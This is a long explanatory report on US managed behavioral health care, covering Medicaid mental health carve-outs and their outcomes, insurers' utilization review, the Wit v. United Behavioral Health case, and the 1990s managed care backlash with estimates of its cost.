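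Across all patients the effect was modest. The odds ratio was 1.18, and patients lost about four days of treatment on average over the year. The effect was much larger among high-risk patients, who had been in hospital for psychosis or needed long-acting injections. In that group, 29 percent missed more than 60 days, compared with 20 percent of the earlier patients, according to a summary by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The odds ratio, adjusted for differences between the two groups, was 1.79, and high-risk patients lost an average of 14 days of treatment. Missed medication raises the risk of acute psychosis, and the decline that follows may be irreversible.

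The study had no comparison group outside Tennessee, so some other change in 1996 could have contributed. But use of the drugs among high-risk patients fell immediately after the switch and stayed down all year, which makes coincidence less likely. It is harder to tell which part of the switch caused the decline. Tennessee combined full financial risk with a rushed launch, a wider group of eligible patients and a budget that providers found inadequate. A slower launch with the same payment terms might have gone better, but the data cannot separate the effect of the payment terms from the effect of the rush.

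### Why Utah and Colorado differ

Utah and Colorado are more useful for judging what fixed payments do without an administrative collapse. In the early to mid-1990s, both states paid community mental health centers a fixed sum to care for Medicaid members. Other areas stayed on fee-for-service, which gave researchers a comparison group. The two programs had similar structures but different results.

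In Utah, the mental health of people with schizophrenia improved on average between 1991 and 1994, but less under the carve-out than in the rest of the state. Underdosing of antipsychotics and antidepressants also became more common. In Colorado, people with severe mental illness did about as well under managed care as under fee-for-service.

The Colorado medication study followed 235 adults with schizophrenia and tracked areas where nonprofit centers held the contract alone separately from those where they shared it with a for-profit firm. Patients in both kinds of managed area became less likely to receive therapy or other psychosocial treatment. In the areas with a for-profit partner, spending on those who did receive it also fell. Use of antipsychotics held steady or rose. Interviewers rated hallucinations, disorganized thinking and unusual beliefs on a standard scale, and these symptoms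 got no worse. By the second year, patients in the for-profit areas had improved slightly more than those under fee-for-service.

That result supports the case for managed care. If patients receive less therapy and do no worse, some of the therapy was probably not helping them, at least with those symptoms. But a sample of 235 people can reveal only moderate or large effects, and the symptom scale does not measure loneliness, housing or the ability to hold a job, which are much of what psychosocial treatment is meant to address.

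Nobody has a firm explanation for the difference between the two states. Donohue and Frank (2000), in *Medicaid Behavioral Health Carve-Outs*, compared three states and suggested that critics of privatization should pay more attention to contract terms, available funding and administrative competence. In Utah, the centers bore some of the risk for hospital care and none for outpatient care during the first two years, then took on full risk for both in the third. The gap in patients' mental health widened over time, which would fit either the stronger incentives or the slow accumulation of poorer care.

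### Costs that moved to someone else

If a carve-out firm saves $1 million and another agency spends $1 million more as a result, the public saves nothing. Massachusetts researchers looked for this kind of cost shifting among Medicaid members disabled by mental illness. In the first year, spending on their care in general hospitals, which the firm paid for, fell from $51 million to $13 million, while spending in state mental hospitals, which it did not pay for, rose from $65 million to $82 million.

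The state hospitals' daily rates went up, but they did not admit more patients or keep them longer, which suggests that the firm had not shifted its patients to the state. *Treatment of long-term psychiatric disorders in the managed care environment*, another study of Massachusetts members with major mental illness, found that spending per person fell by about 25 percent and that neither admissions nor their costs shifted to the state mental health department.

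There is better evidence that costs shifted to the pharmacy budget, which Medicaid paid directly. Among people with schizophrenia, drug costs rose by 51 percent by the second year after the carve-out, and total public spending on their care barely changed, from $143 million to $142 million. The carve-out may not have caused all of the rise in drug costs, because new and more expensive antipsychotics were coming onto the market. Some of the extra spending on drugs and general medicine may also have paid for care that patients had previously gone without.

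Norton, Dickey and Lindrooth (1997), in *Cost shifting in a mental health carve-out for the AFDC population*, found a different pattern among people who had Medicaid because they received Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash welfare program of the time. Outpatient treatment and some medication replaced hospital care, and there was little or no sign that costs moved to other medical services. Total public spending per person fell by only about 3 percent. Most of these members were not seriously ill, so the firm had few expensive patients to shift elsewhere and little money to save.

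None of those figures include costs to the patients' families. In the late 1990s, researchers in Florida interviewed 628 adults with severe mental illness about every two months for a year. They asked about treatment, housing and arrests, and about money and help from relatives. Some lived around Tampa Bay, where Medicaid required them to join either a general managed care plan or a carve-out. The others lived near Jacksonville and had fee-for-service Medicaid. *Medicaid Managed Care and the Distribution of Societal Costs* (2008) reported that managed care tended to cost Medicaid less, but that higher private costs cancelled the saving. Most of the extra private cost was time that relatives spent caring for the patient, which the researchers valued at the minimum wage.

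Clinical outcomes did not differ between the plans, and the researchers suggested that unpaid family care might be the reason. If so, other studies that found lower spending and no harm may have missed that families were preventing the harm. The Florida evidence is only suggestive, because the study had no measurements from before managed care began and compared two cities that differed in other ways. More of the Jacksonville patients lived in supported housing, where relatives have less to do. After the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in private costs remained, but the saving to Medicaid became statistically marginal.

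Domino, Norton and colleagues (2004) used the jail, Medicaid and mental health records of 47,300 adults in King County, Washington, to test whether people had ended up in jail because of managed care. The Florida researchers cited that work as consistent with their own unadjusted finding that people in managed care had more contact with the legal system. Domino and her co-authors later corrected an inflation error in their spending estimates and said the correction did not change their policy conclusions.

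### When states reversed course

States have since moved away from carve-outs. Twenty had them in their Medicaid managed care programs in 2004, but only six did in 2019. Advocates of the change hoped that having one company manage both physical and mental health care would improve coordination. The change also let researchers study what happened when states ended carve-outs.

*Access, Utilization, and Quality of Behavioral Health Integration in Medicaid Managed Care* (McConnell, Edelstein and colleagues, 2023) covers about 1.45 million Medicaid members in Washington State. Groups of counties ended their carve-outs at different times, so those that had not yet switched served as a comparison. The change had no significant effect on therapy visits, emergency visits, hospital stays, self-harm or most other measures. Among people with serious mental illness, employment fell by 0.9 percentage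 points from about 31 percent, and the share arrested rose by 0.5 points from about 4 percent. With so many outcomes tested, these two small changes could easily be due to chance.

Interviews with 24 people who had worked through the transition help explain the result. The interviewees described new contracts and billing systems but little change in how clinics treated patients. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a 13 percent fall in outpatient mental health visits for the seriously ill, and the study followed most of the counties for a year or less.

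Washington's experience is weak evidence about whether managed care itself is harmful, because its patients had managed care both before and after the change. The state changed which company held the budget but kept the incentive to economize. Maryland changed the incentive in 2015, when it took addiction treatment away from health plans that received a fixed sum per member and began paying for it through fee-for-service. Researchers also call this a carve-out, although it is nearly the opposite of what the carve-out firms of the 1990s did.

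*Association Between Medicaid Managed Care Coverage of Substance Use Services and Treatment* (Auty, Cole and Wallace, 2022) compared Maryland with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other states chosen to resemble Maryland before the change. Over the next two years, admissions to addiction treatment rose 104 percent relative to the blend, entirely in outpatient care. The same analysis of 30 other places that had made no such change found no similar increase in any of them.

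Something in Maryland's policy therefore had a large effect. But the state also relaxed its limits on the use of addiction treatment at about the same time. Its own evaluation found no increase in the number of people treated, which suggests the same patients were admitted more often. Nebraska made the opposite change in 2017, moving addiction treatment from a separate firm into its general managed care plans. Its admissions fell by an estimated 33 percent, but the uncertainty ranged from a 54 percent fall to a 30 percent rise, and four of the 30 comparison runs produced similar changes.

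Newer research has been mostly inconclusive. A 2024 Better Care Playbook roundup of evidence on states that brought mental health back into their general plans found that results varied by state and by type of patient. Some patients, such as young people in foster care, have hardly been studied. *Systematic Review of Managed Care Medicaid Outcomes Versus Fee-for-Service Medicaid Outcomes* (2026) includes three articles on mental health care for this group, all based on the Colorado program that began in 1995.

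### Where the savings came from

Evaluations from the 1990s consistently found that carve-outs reduced hospital use and, at least at first, the payer's spending. In *Managed behavioral health care*, Shepard, Daley and colleagues (2005) credited the Massachusetts Medicaid carve-out with sustained savings, wider access and better scores on major quality measures. Findings differ for people who were already very ill, the group whose care yielded the firms' largest savings.

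In the first year of the Massachusetts program, spending per member was 37 percent below projections for disabled members and 16 percent below for everyone else. Even in the welfare group, where total spending hardly changed, spending on people with a major mental illness fell by 17 percent. This pattern doesn't prove neglect, because a firm looking for savings will find most of them where most of the money is spent. The 30-day hospital readmission rate for disabled members fell slightly, from 26 to 23 percent. But among those disabled by mental illness, the share of hospital patients who had no follow-up care after discharge rose from 26 to 37 percent in the first year.

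Children did less well on the same measures. Their readmission rate rose from under 8 percent to over 10 percent, and clinicians who treated children in hospital were more critical of the firm's decisions than other clinicians. Dickey, Normand and Norton (2001) found that spending per child fell most for disabled children, whose continuity of care appeared to decline, and that the state mental health department acted as a safety net for the most seriously ill.

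For adults with schizophrenia, results were worse in Utah than in Colorado. The Utah patients whose mental health was worst at the start fell furthest behind their counterparts under ordinary Medicaid.

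## Studies and court findings on utilization review of mental health care

Research on utilization review found that reviewers seldom refused a request but shortened many psychiatric stays, and that patients whose stays they shortened were more likely to return to hospital. Studies of whole carve-outs can't show how much of the savings came from review and how much from lower prices.

### The steps of a review

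Suppose a psychiatric hospital admits a woman after a suicide attempt, and on her fourth day her psychiatrist wants to keep her for five more. By phone or on a form, the hospital asks the insurer or its carve-out firm to approve the extra days and reports her diagnosis, symptoms, medication, risk of suicide and treatment plan. The insurer decides how much to ask and how often. For outpatient therapy around 2000, the carve-out firm Magellan used a form that listed four symptoms, while Maryland's standard form listed 56. Long forms and frequent reviews take clinicians' time, and a busy clinician may decide a few more sessions aren't worth the paperwork.

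A reviewer then compares the request with the insurer's criteria for medical necessity. If the criteria cover a hospital day only while a patient is in immediate danger, the woman may no longer qualify on the first morning she says she doesn't want to die. If they also cover care that prevents a relapse, she probably still qualifies. The people who write the criteria can therefore reduce the insurer's spending without reviewing individual patients' files.

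The first reviewer is usually a nurse or therapist. At United Behavioral Health in 1998, reviewers were psychologists or clinicians with master's degrees, with an average of eight years of clinical experience. A supervisor had to sign off on every denial, and a medical director took part in denials of hospital care. Denying care therefore took more work than approving it, which favored patients. Other firms used clerks with scripts. One clinician told researchers that while a suicidal patient waited for an ambulance, the firm's employee read out questions about hygiene. A firm can save money at this step by hiring less qualified staff, giving them more cases or rewarding them for shorter stays.

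If the first reviewer has doubts, a doctor working for the insurer may call the patient's psychiatrist and offer two days of hospital care instead of five. A psychiatrist who expects to lose the argument, or has other patients waiting, may settle for two. If the hospital then changes its request to two days, the insurer may record the request as fully approved.

The insurer then approves the care, approves less of it or refuses it, and sends a notice with its reasons and the patient's appeal rights. A refusal formally concerns payment, so the hospital may keep the patient if either of them can cover the cost. Vague reasons save the insurer work and are hard to contest. In March 2026, a federal judge in Utah ordered two United companies to pay for a boy's residential treatment. A court had already sent the claim back once, and the companies' second refusal again gave no real reasoning, according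 to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealthcare Told to Pay Mental Health Residential Benefits* (2026).

### Why few denials can mean much less care

Researchers examined 1997 records from United Behavioral Health, then the third-largest carve-out firm, for 51 employer plans with 230,532 members. Of the 6,995 people who saw clinicians in the firm's network, 57 percent went through at least one review, and one person went through 59. Reviewers approved 91.8 percent of requests as submitted, approved less than the clinician wanted in 1.3 percent of cases, and refused 0.8 percent. In another 6 percent, they authorized a last set of visits, and the firm said the clinician had agreed that treatment would then end.

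The firm chose to open its records, so it may have been more lenient than its competitors. But even an accurate denial rate is a poor measure of how much care is lost to review. Suppose 100 therapists each think a patient needs 20 more sessions, but request 12 because they expect the reviewer to reject 20. The reviewer approves 99 requests and refuses one. The denial rate is 1 percent, but patients get 1,188 sessions instead of 2,000, or 41 percent fewer. A firm can also remove therapists from its network for requesting too much care, which leaves it with few requests to deny.

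In a survey of United Behavioral Health patients who finished therapy in early 1998, 79 percent of the 190 respondents said they had decided to end treatment themselves, often because they had met at least some of their goals. Ten said the firm had refused to authorize more sessions, but its records showed a formal refusal in only one of those cases. In three others the therapist had never asked for more sessions, and in three more the therapist had accepted the reviewer's suggestion to stop.

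Review therefore probably ended little therapy in this group, and when it did, there was rarely a denial on record. The survey is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Only half the patients replied, the therapists were reporting to a firm that sent them patients, and the researchers wanted people without industry ties to repeat the study.

Reviewers had much more effect on hospital care. Wickizer and Lessler (1998) studied reviews of all kinds of hospital care for 49,654 privately insured adults between 1989 and 1993. Reviewers refused fewer than 1 percent of admissions. Limits on length of stay accounted for 83 percent of the total reduction in hospital care, according to the *Annotated Bibliography for Managed Behavioral Health Care 1989-1999*. Mental health patients made up 5.7 percent of the group but accounted for 54.7 percent of the days that reviewers cut, so they lost about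 20 times as many days per patient as other patients in the group.

Psychiatric stays were a natural target for utilization review because they tended to be long, doctors disagreed about how long they should be, and reviewing them was profitable. The same bibliography describes an analysis by Hersch (1994) of a program covering about 3.4 million people. In that program, managing a psychiatric hospital stay in 1993 saved seven times as much as managing a surgical case and 20 times as much as a maternity case.

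### Therapists who know someone is checking

The sentinel effect occurs when clinicians provide less care because they know a reviewer is watching. *The Sentinel Effect in an Outpatient Managed Care Setting* (Howard, 1998) looked for this effect in therapists who were authorized for 6, 10 or 19 sessions and could get more without restriction. Psychologists with doctorates used up to 2.5 more sessions than a control group, and therapists with master's degrees used up to 5.5 more. Howard concluded that managing sessions was worth its cost for the therapists with master's degrees but not for the psychologists.

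Liu, Sturm and Cuffel (2000) found that treatment lasted longer when a firm authorized more sessions at a time. This suggests that a firm could shorten therapy by authorizing five sessions at a time instead of ten, without refusing anyone.

A test at United Behavioral Health did not support this. In July 1998 the firm began authorizing ten sessions at a time instead of five for more than 145,000 Ohio employees and dependents. In *Effects of Changing From Five to Ten Preauthorized Outpatient Sessions*, Compton and Burns found no significant change in monthly use or costs after adjusting for earlier trends and the time of year. They cautioned that this group had stable use and a well-established network of therapists. Therapists who had worked with the firm for years may also have kept their habits after the rule changed, in which case one would learn less from relaxing a limit than from imposing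 one.

A survey of psychiatrists is similarly hard to interpret. Psychiatric News' *Utilization Review Drives Treatment Plan Alterations* reported that psychiatrists changed the treatment plans of 31.5 percent of patients whose care was subject to some form of management, compared with 15.5 percent of other patients. Many cut the number of visits or moved patients to another form of treatment, such as group therapy. Despite the headline, these changes were associated with other management techniques, such as restrictions on medication, but not with utilization review. The sentinel effect is plausible and has some support, but these studies don't establish its size.

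### Shorter stays and returns to hospital

In another 1998 paper, Wickizer and Lessler studied more than 2,000 privately insured psychiatric patients over five years. Patients were more likely to be readmitted within 60 days if reviewers had restricted their stays. Wickizer and Lessler regarded these readmissions as a sign of poor care.

Comparing readmission rates for long and short stays is difficult because the sickest patients tend to stay longest and return most often, which can make a long stay look harmful. Wickizer and Lessler partly avoided this problem by studying reviewers' cuts to the number of days requested. But reviewers can cut more days when a psychiatrist requests more, and those patients may be sicker to begin with.

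In *Use of Claims Data to Examine the Impact of Length of Inpatient* (2004), Figueroa, Harman and Engberg analyzed insurance claims for 5,735 people hospitalized for a psychiatric disorder in 1997 or 1998. They predicted each patient's length of stay from the average psychiatric stay in the hospital's zip code, which served as an instrumental variable. Patients in areas with short stays are likely to go home sooner for reasons unrelated to how ill they are. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary analysis, which used patients' actual stays.

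| Change in stay | Ordinary analysis: readmissions per 100 patients within 30 days | Instrumental variable: readmissions per 100 patients within 30 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| From 7 days to 6 | 11.8 to 12.1 (up 2.5%) | 4.0 to 4.7 (up 17.5%) |
| From 4 days to 3 | 13.5 to 14.4 (up 6.7%) | 9.0 to 13.6 (up 51.1%) |

Both methods link shorter stays to more readmissions, and both show a larger effect when the stay is already short. The size of the effect is much less certain, since one method's estimates are about seven times the other's. The larger estimates are right only if areas with short stays don't also have other causes of readmission, such as worse outpatient care. The researchers found no link between local lengths of stay and the measures of illness in their data, but they could not test for differences the data didn't include.

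Other studies found no harm. Lyons, whose work Figueroa and colleagues discuss, followed 255 patients in a managed care program and found no evidence that early discharge led to readmission. Frank and Brookmeyer (1995) found that, among employees of large companies and their families who had been hospitalized for depression, requiring approval before admission was associated with shorter episodes and fewer readmissions.

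*Psychiatric readmissions and their association with environmental and health system characteristics* (Kalseth, Lassemo and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 35 studies from several countries and found only one, by Wickizer and Lessler, that tested utilization management. The review found consistently that hospitals and areas with longer average stays had fewer readmissions. In one study, patients discharged early to free beds were far more likely to return than those discharged as usual.

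Very short stays therefore probably harm some patients, but it is unclear how much of that harm insurers' reviewers cause. The effect of cutting a stay also seems to depend on its original length. In the late 1980s, minors with conduct and attention disorders were spending a month in California's private hospitals, and cutting a week from such a stay carried less risk than sending a patient home on the third day.

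### The case for checking

Hospitals that held patients until their insurance ran out needed to be questioned, and file reviews in Oklahoma and Louisiana had shown ample reason to do so. An unnecessary stay deprives patients of liberty, keeps them from school or work, and exposes them to the risks of treatment, so refusing to pay for one can protect patients as well as the budget.

Early evidence suggested that review had the most effect where people used the most care. The Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989) describes an analysis of one insurer's clients from 1984 to 1986 that covered all medical care. Review reduced hospital admissions by 13 percent, hospital days by 11 percent and total spending by 6 percent. Employers whose workers had used a lot of care saw significant reductions, while those with low use did not. This pattern would be expected if reviewers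 were mostly cutting unnecessary care, although unusually high use also tends to fall without review. Review lowered costs once, after which they grew about as fast as before.

Gotowka and Smith (1991) compared about 16,000 people covered by the insurer Aetna's psychiatric review program with 11,000 who were not. The program reduced admissions and lengths of stay. They also found that patients admitted between Tuesday and Friday often stayed through an extra weekend. These extra days had no obvious medical purpose and reflected hospital schedules more than illness.

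Practice also varies between hospitals. *Length of Inpatient Stay of Persons With Serious Mental Illness* covers 45,497 adults discharged from 106 Pennsylvania hospitals in 2006. The average stay was 10 days, with a standard deviation of three, and stays were longer at psychiatric hospitals than at general hospitals even after adjusting for the mix of patients. These differences persisted after two decades of managed care. Such differences suggest that habit or payment affects treatment, but a reviewer can't tell from them which hospital's practice is right.

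Defenders add that a reviewer can check whether a proposed treatment fits the patient by comparing it with clinical guidelines, and can look at the provider's credentials. Mercer, which advises employers on benefits, argues that some prior authorization is worth keeping because it protects patients as well as the plan.

Contact with a care manager may help patients even when it isn't part of a decision about whether to pay for care. Psychiatric News (2025) reported on 5,140 Medicaid members in Pennsylvania after their first psychiatric admission. About half had a 10-to-20-minute conversation with a trained care manager. Of those, 9 percent returned to a psychiatric hospital within 30 days, compared with 11 percent of the others. They were also more likely to go to an outpatient appointment. Researchers did not assign patients at random, and some patients missed the conversation because they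 left the hospital early, so part of the difference may have other causes.

### Where insurers still require approval

Insurers concluded that reviewing routine therapy was often not worth the expense. Around 2000, one firm told researchers that 99 percent of its cases were "managed fine" without case-by-case management. Several firms had set up automated phone lines that approved ordinary requests, and staff checked a sample afterward.

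*How Do Private Health Plans Manage Specialty Behavioral Health Treatment Entry* (2017), a national survey of private insurers, found that 4.7 percent of insurance products required prior authorization for outpatient mental health care in 2010, compared with about 68 percent in 1999. Part of the drop came between 2009 and 2010, perhaps because insurers expected the new parity rules to forbid stricter review of mental health care. But 75 percent still required approval to continue outpatient treatment, and at least 95 percent required prior authorization for more intensive care, such as day programs, residential treatment and hospital stays.

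Medicare Advantage plans now follow a similar pattern. In 2025, GAO examined nine of the organizations that run them, according to BastionGPT's *Prior Authorization Request*, a software vendor's guide. Eight required prior authorization for some mental health care, almost always the more intensive kinds, and none required it for in-network psychotherapy.

Prior authorization for psychiatric drugs may carry more risk, because a patient who is stable on one drug may relapse if the insurer requires another. Researchers surveyed physicians in ten states about their psychiatric patients on Medicaid. About half the patients had had some problem getting or staying on medication, and those patients were 3.6 times as likely as the others to have had an adverse event. Sicker patients are more likely both to need drugs that require approval and to have a crisis, so the survey cannot show that the restrictions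 caused the harm. A fifth of the physicians had changed or stopped a drug rather than ask for an exception or appeal, and a count of denials would miss many of those patients.

### Wit v. United Behavioral Health

In the 2010 survey, 79 percent of products used criteria that the insurer or its carve-out firm had written, often alongside criteria from a professional society. A class action against United Behavioral Health showed outsiders in unusual detail how one company wrote its criteria. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder brought the case in 2014 and represents more than 65,000 members of employer health plans. The members argued that United's guidelines covered treatment for acute crises but neglected the underlying longer-term illness.

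In March 2019, after a trial without a jury, Magistrate Judge Joseph Spero largely agreed. He found that accepted standards of care call for treating the underlying condition as well as the crisis, using a less intensive setting only when it would be as effective, and continuing care to keep a patient from getting worse. He found that United's guidelines fell short of these standards because they put too much weight on acute symptoms. Under the guidelines, a person with a long-standing addiction could lose coverage for residential treatment once the immediate danger had passed, even if a relapse was likely.

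Spero also found that financial considerations had affected the guidelines, which employees from United's finance and affordability departments helped develop. United's clinicians had recommended adopting the American Society of Addiction Medicine's criteria for addiction treatment, but the company declined because its finance department would not approve the change. A reviewer who applied the resulting guidelines conscientiously would have denied coverage to some patients who qualified under accepted standards, and an audit of whether reviewers followed the guidelines would not have detected the problem.

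In 2020 Spero ordered United to reprocess about 67,000 denied claims and put it under a court-appointed monitor for ten years. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed much of the judgment in 2023. Mondaq's *Class Achieves Partial Victory in United Mental Health Claims Battle* explains that the court found Spero had misread the insurance plans, which excluded treatment that fell below accepted standards but did not have to cover all treatment that met them. The court also overturned class status for the claim that United had wrongly denied benefits. According to The Kennedy Forum, a mental health advocacy group, a ruling in September 2024 made it even less likely that United would ever have to reprocess the claims.

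The Ninth Circuit left room for a narrower claim under ERISA, which requires those who run employee benefit plans to act loyally and prudently in members' interests. Wille's *United Behavioral Health Patients’ Coverage Fight Not Dead Yet* explains that the court's reading of the plans defeated the claim that United failed to follow their terms, but not the claim that it adopted the guidelines for its own gain. In August 2025, Spero again held that United had breached its duties by putting its financial interests ahead of members' when it wrote its guidelines from 2011 to 2017, according to Zuckerman Spaeder.

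Spero's finding is stronger evidence than a complaint or a survey because United could contest it at trial. But it concerns only one company, and it does not establish how many of the 67,000 denials would have been approvals under better guidelines. Reprocessing the claims would have partly answered that question.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Remedies Order* replaced the entire 2020 order. For five years, any criteria United uses to apply accepted standards of care in ERISA plans must accurately reflect those standards, according to Mealey's, in *Wit, Related Case Get New Remedies Order On Mental Health, Substance Use* (2026). In June 2026 the patients' lawyers asked for up to $33 million in fees and expenses, as Law360's *David Wit, et al v. United Behavioral Health* reported. A separate suit accuses the company of deliberately designing its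 policies to reduce the number and value of claims it approves. Another judge of the same court let that suit go ahead in *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss or Strike* (2025), without deciding whether the accusation is true.

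## Surveys and spending studies of the managed care backlash

Many Americans suspected that insurers put money ahead of patients long before the Wit trial. In the late 1990s that suspicion grew into the managed care backlash, in which public opinion, news coverage and state law turned against insurers' cost controls. The backlash mostly concerned general medicine, but it is the clearest case of the public forcing insurers to retreat. Its main target was the health maintenance organization (HMO), the strictest common type of managed care plan. An HMO usually pays only for care from its own network of doctors and hospitals, and members often need a referral from a primary care doctor to see a specialist.

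### Satisfied members who feared getting sick

KFF, a health research organization then called the Kaiser Family Foundation, surveyed 1,204 adults by telephone in late summer 1997 for its *Kaiser/Harvard National Survey of Americans’ Views on Managed Care* (1997). Many people did not know what kind of insurance they had, so the researchers sorted 778 insured respondents under 65 by the rules of their plans. A plan counted as strict managed care if members had to pay more for doctors not on its list, choose a primary care doctor or group, and get referrals. Plans with only some of these rules counted as looser managed care, and plans with none counted as traditional insurance.

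| | Strict managed care | Looser managed care | Traditional insurance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of the 778 respondents | 34% | 45% | 21% |
| Graded their own plan A or B | 64% | 68% | 76% |
| Worried that if they were sick, the plan would care more about saving money than about the best treatment | 61% | 51% | 34% |
| Trusted the plan to do the right thing "just about always" | 30% | 31% | 55% |
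| Thought the plan "very likely" to pay most of the cost of a serious illness | 44% | 54% | 69% |

Most people in every group liked their plan. The groups differed much more in what they expected if they became seriously ill. Only about 160 respondents had traditional insurance, so the figures for them could be off by about eight points, too little to explain a 27-point gap in worry about cost.

Robert Blendon, a Harvard professor of health policy, and colleagues argued in *Understanding the Managed Care Backlash* (1998) that the backlash came from common annoyances combined with rare but frightening stories. In the 1997 survey, 59 percent of the public said managed care had made it harder for sick people to see specialists, and 61 percent said it had cut the time doctors spent with patients. As for the frightening stories, 66 percent thought HMOs often or sometimes held back a child's cancer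 treatment. In a talk reported in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Trim the Fat, Not the Bone*, Blendon showed a headline about a father who said an HMO had skimped on cancer treatment. He compared it to the crash of a ValuJet airliner, which passengers remember even though a single crash is poor evidence of how safe flying is.

The fear had some basis, though. Cato Institute's *Getting Beyond Managed Care Backlash* (1998), an article that opposed new regulation, cited a review of more than 90 studies in which HMOs did better than other plans about as often as they did worse. It also cited a 1996 study of chronically ill patients, in which the physical health of elderly and poor patients was more than twice as likely to decline in HMOs as under fee-for-service. A healthy member could reasonably be content with an HMO and still worry about growing old and sick in one. Among people who thought managed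 care plans did a bad job, 39 percent gave their own experience as the main reason, 32 percent cited family or friends, and 22 percent cited the media, although people may not notice how much the news affects them.

Many workers had not chosen managed care, which added to their resentment. Gawande and colleagues (1998), in *Does Dissatisfaction with Health Plans Stem from Having No Choices?*, found that lacking a choice of plan mattered as much to dissatisfaction as being in managed care. Workers whose employer switched everyone to an HMO might also have to change doctors. Economists think workers got much of the savings back in higher wages, but pay slips did not show this. In the 1997 survey, 72 percent thought the savings went to insurers as profit, and only 28 percent thought managed care had helped bring down the country's health costs.

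### State laws and the failed federal bill

Nearly every state passed laws restricting managed care, most of them between 1996 and 2001. *The Impact of the Political Response to the Managed Care Backlash* (Pinkovskiy, 2014), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper, lists about 760 provisions of 27 types. The average state had about 15 in force by the mid-2000s, with a range of 2 to 33.

| Type of law | Provisions | Examples |
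|---|---:|---|
| Access to physicians and treatment | 301 | Seeing a gynecologist without a referral; keeping the same doctor during a long illness; coverage of emergency care |
| Insurers' dealings with providers | 179 | Bans on "gag clauses" limiting what doctors could tell patients; bans on financial incentives for doctors; a duty to accept any willing provider into the network |
| Mandated benefits | 146 | Minimum hospital stays after childbirth; diabetes supplies; breast reconstruction after cancer |
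| Appeals and liability | 135 | Independent review of denials; insurers' liability for harm caused by a denial |

None of the 27 types dealt specifically with mental health care, though many of the laws covered it along with the rest of medicine. California, Oregon and Massachusetts had high HMO membership but passed fewer laws than Texas, Virginia or Kentucky, where HMOs enrolled a smaller share of the population. Local politics therefore seems to have mattered as much as local experience of managed care.

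ERISA kept these laws from applying to self-insured plans, so protecting everyone required an act of Congress. In November 1997 a presidential commission proposed a consumer bill of rights, and in February 1998 President Clinton ordered federal health programs to provide similar guarantees. By 1999 both parties had bills covering private plans. According to the Cato Institute article, all the major bills would have required plans to pay for any emergency room visit that an ordinary person would have thought necessary.

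The parties disagreed about who could sue and who would decide what was medically necessary. ERISA largely prevented members of employer plans from suing under state law over harm caused by a denial. Democrats and some Republicans wanted to allow such suits. Republican leaders' bills did not allow them and let plans decide what care was necessary. In 1999 the House passed a bill that allowed suits. By Pinkovskiy's count, all but five Democrats voted for it and nearly three-quarters of Republicans voted against it. The Senate passed a narrower bill, and negotiators could not reconcile the two. In 2001 both chambers again passed bills but could not agree on how far to limit lawsuits.

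Opponents had a reasonable argument about cost. Miller and Conko warned in the Cato article that new mandates would raise premiums, and that reporting rules would favor the most restrictive HMOs because those already collected the most data. When the 1997 survey mentioned that regulation would raise costs, 52 percent of voters still wanted the government to protect managed care members, while 40 percent did not think it worth the price. *The Managed Care Backlash* (Mechanic 2001) argued that the dispute diverted attention from more important problems in health care.

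### Estimating what the backlash cost

Personal health spending, which excludes items such as insurers' administrative costs, had risen for decades as a share of GDP. It held steady during the peak years of managed care, at 12.1 percent in 1993 and 11.9 percent in 2000, then rose to 13.5 percent by 2005. Pinkovskiy tested whether the backlash caused this later rise.

Simply comparing states with many laws and states with few would be misleading, because they differ in other ways. Pinkovskiy instead reasoned that restricting managed care should raise spending mainly where managed care had been holding it down. The model, in simplified notation, is

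share = state effect + year effect + δ × last year's share + β × laws + γ × laws × HMOs

"Share" is a state's health spending as a percentage of its economy, "laws" is the number of backlash laws in force the year before, and "HMOs" is the fraction of the state's population in HMOs in 1995. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for national trends. The main coefficient, γ, measures how much more a law raised spending where HMO enrollment was higher.

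Pinkovskiy estimated β at −0.007 and γ at 0.119. A typical state had 15.2 laws and 14.5 percent of its people in HMOs, so the backlash raised its health share by

15.2 × (0.119 × 0.145 − 0.007) ≈ 0.16 percentage points a year.

Because δ was close to 1, each year's increase carried over almost fully into the next. The model predicts that without the political response, health spending would have been 11.5 percent of GDP in 2005, about 2 points lower than it was. The difference is $235 billion, more than three-quarters of Medicare spending that year. The 90 percent confidence interval for the predicted share runs from 9.8 to 13.3 percent, so the effect could have been much smaller.

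In states with many HMO members, spending grew slowly before the main wave of laws. Within two years of that wave, it was growing as fast as in other states. Much of the extra money appears to have gone into higher pay. Pinkovskiy attributes to the backlash an 11 percent rise in relative pay at hospitals and a 19 percent rise at doctors' offices and other outpatient providers. Time spent in hospital rose by 6 to 8 percent. Laws on insurers' dealings with providers had the largest effect on spending, while laws giving patients easier access to doctors may have lowered it. If so, states could have removed some restrictions that patients most resented at little cost. However, states that passed one kind of law may have differed in other ways from those that passed another.

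### Doubts about the estimate

The result depends heavily on the statistical method. The table shows what several methods predict for 2005 from the same data. The actual share that year was 13.48 percent.

| Method | Predicted share of GDP without the laws (90% interval) | Implied effect of the backlash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignoring the previous year's spending | 14.27 (14.08–14.46) | −0.8 points |
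| Ordinary regression including it | 13.28 (12.50–14.11) | +0.2 |
| Arellano–Bond, a standard method for such data | 12.83 (11.55–14.17) | +0.7 |
| Blundell–Bond, a refinement of it | 13.53 (12.49–14.63) | −0.1 |
| Pinkovskiy's preferred method | 11.52 (9.83–13.25) | +2.0 |
| Modeling only the change from year to year | 11.92 (10.95–12.88) | +1.6 |

Pinkovskiy argues that the smaller estimates are less trustworthy because the standard methods perform badly when spending changes this slowly. The last method is simple and also gives a large effect, but it assumes that δ is exactly 1. A reader who doubts that assumption could reasonably conclude that the data do not establish the size of the effect.

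The estimate is also large compared with what HMOs were saving on their own members. A 1995 Congressional Budget Office study, cited in the Cato article, found that HMO members used 7.8 percent less care than people with traditional insurance. At their peak, HMOs covered about 30 percent of the population. If all those members had moved to traditional insurance, the extra care would have added only about 0.3 points of GDP. Most of a 2-point effect would therefore have to come from higher prices and from people outside HMOs. Pinkovskiy argues that it did, because doctors tend to treat all their privately insured patients alike and other insurers had to compete with HMOs on price. Pinkovskiy also uses the number of laws as a measure of the whole political response, including the threat of more laws, so the estimate cannot show the cost of any particular protection.

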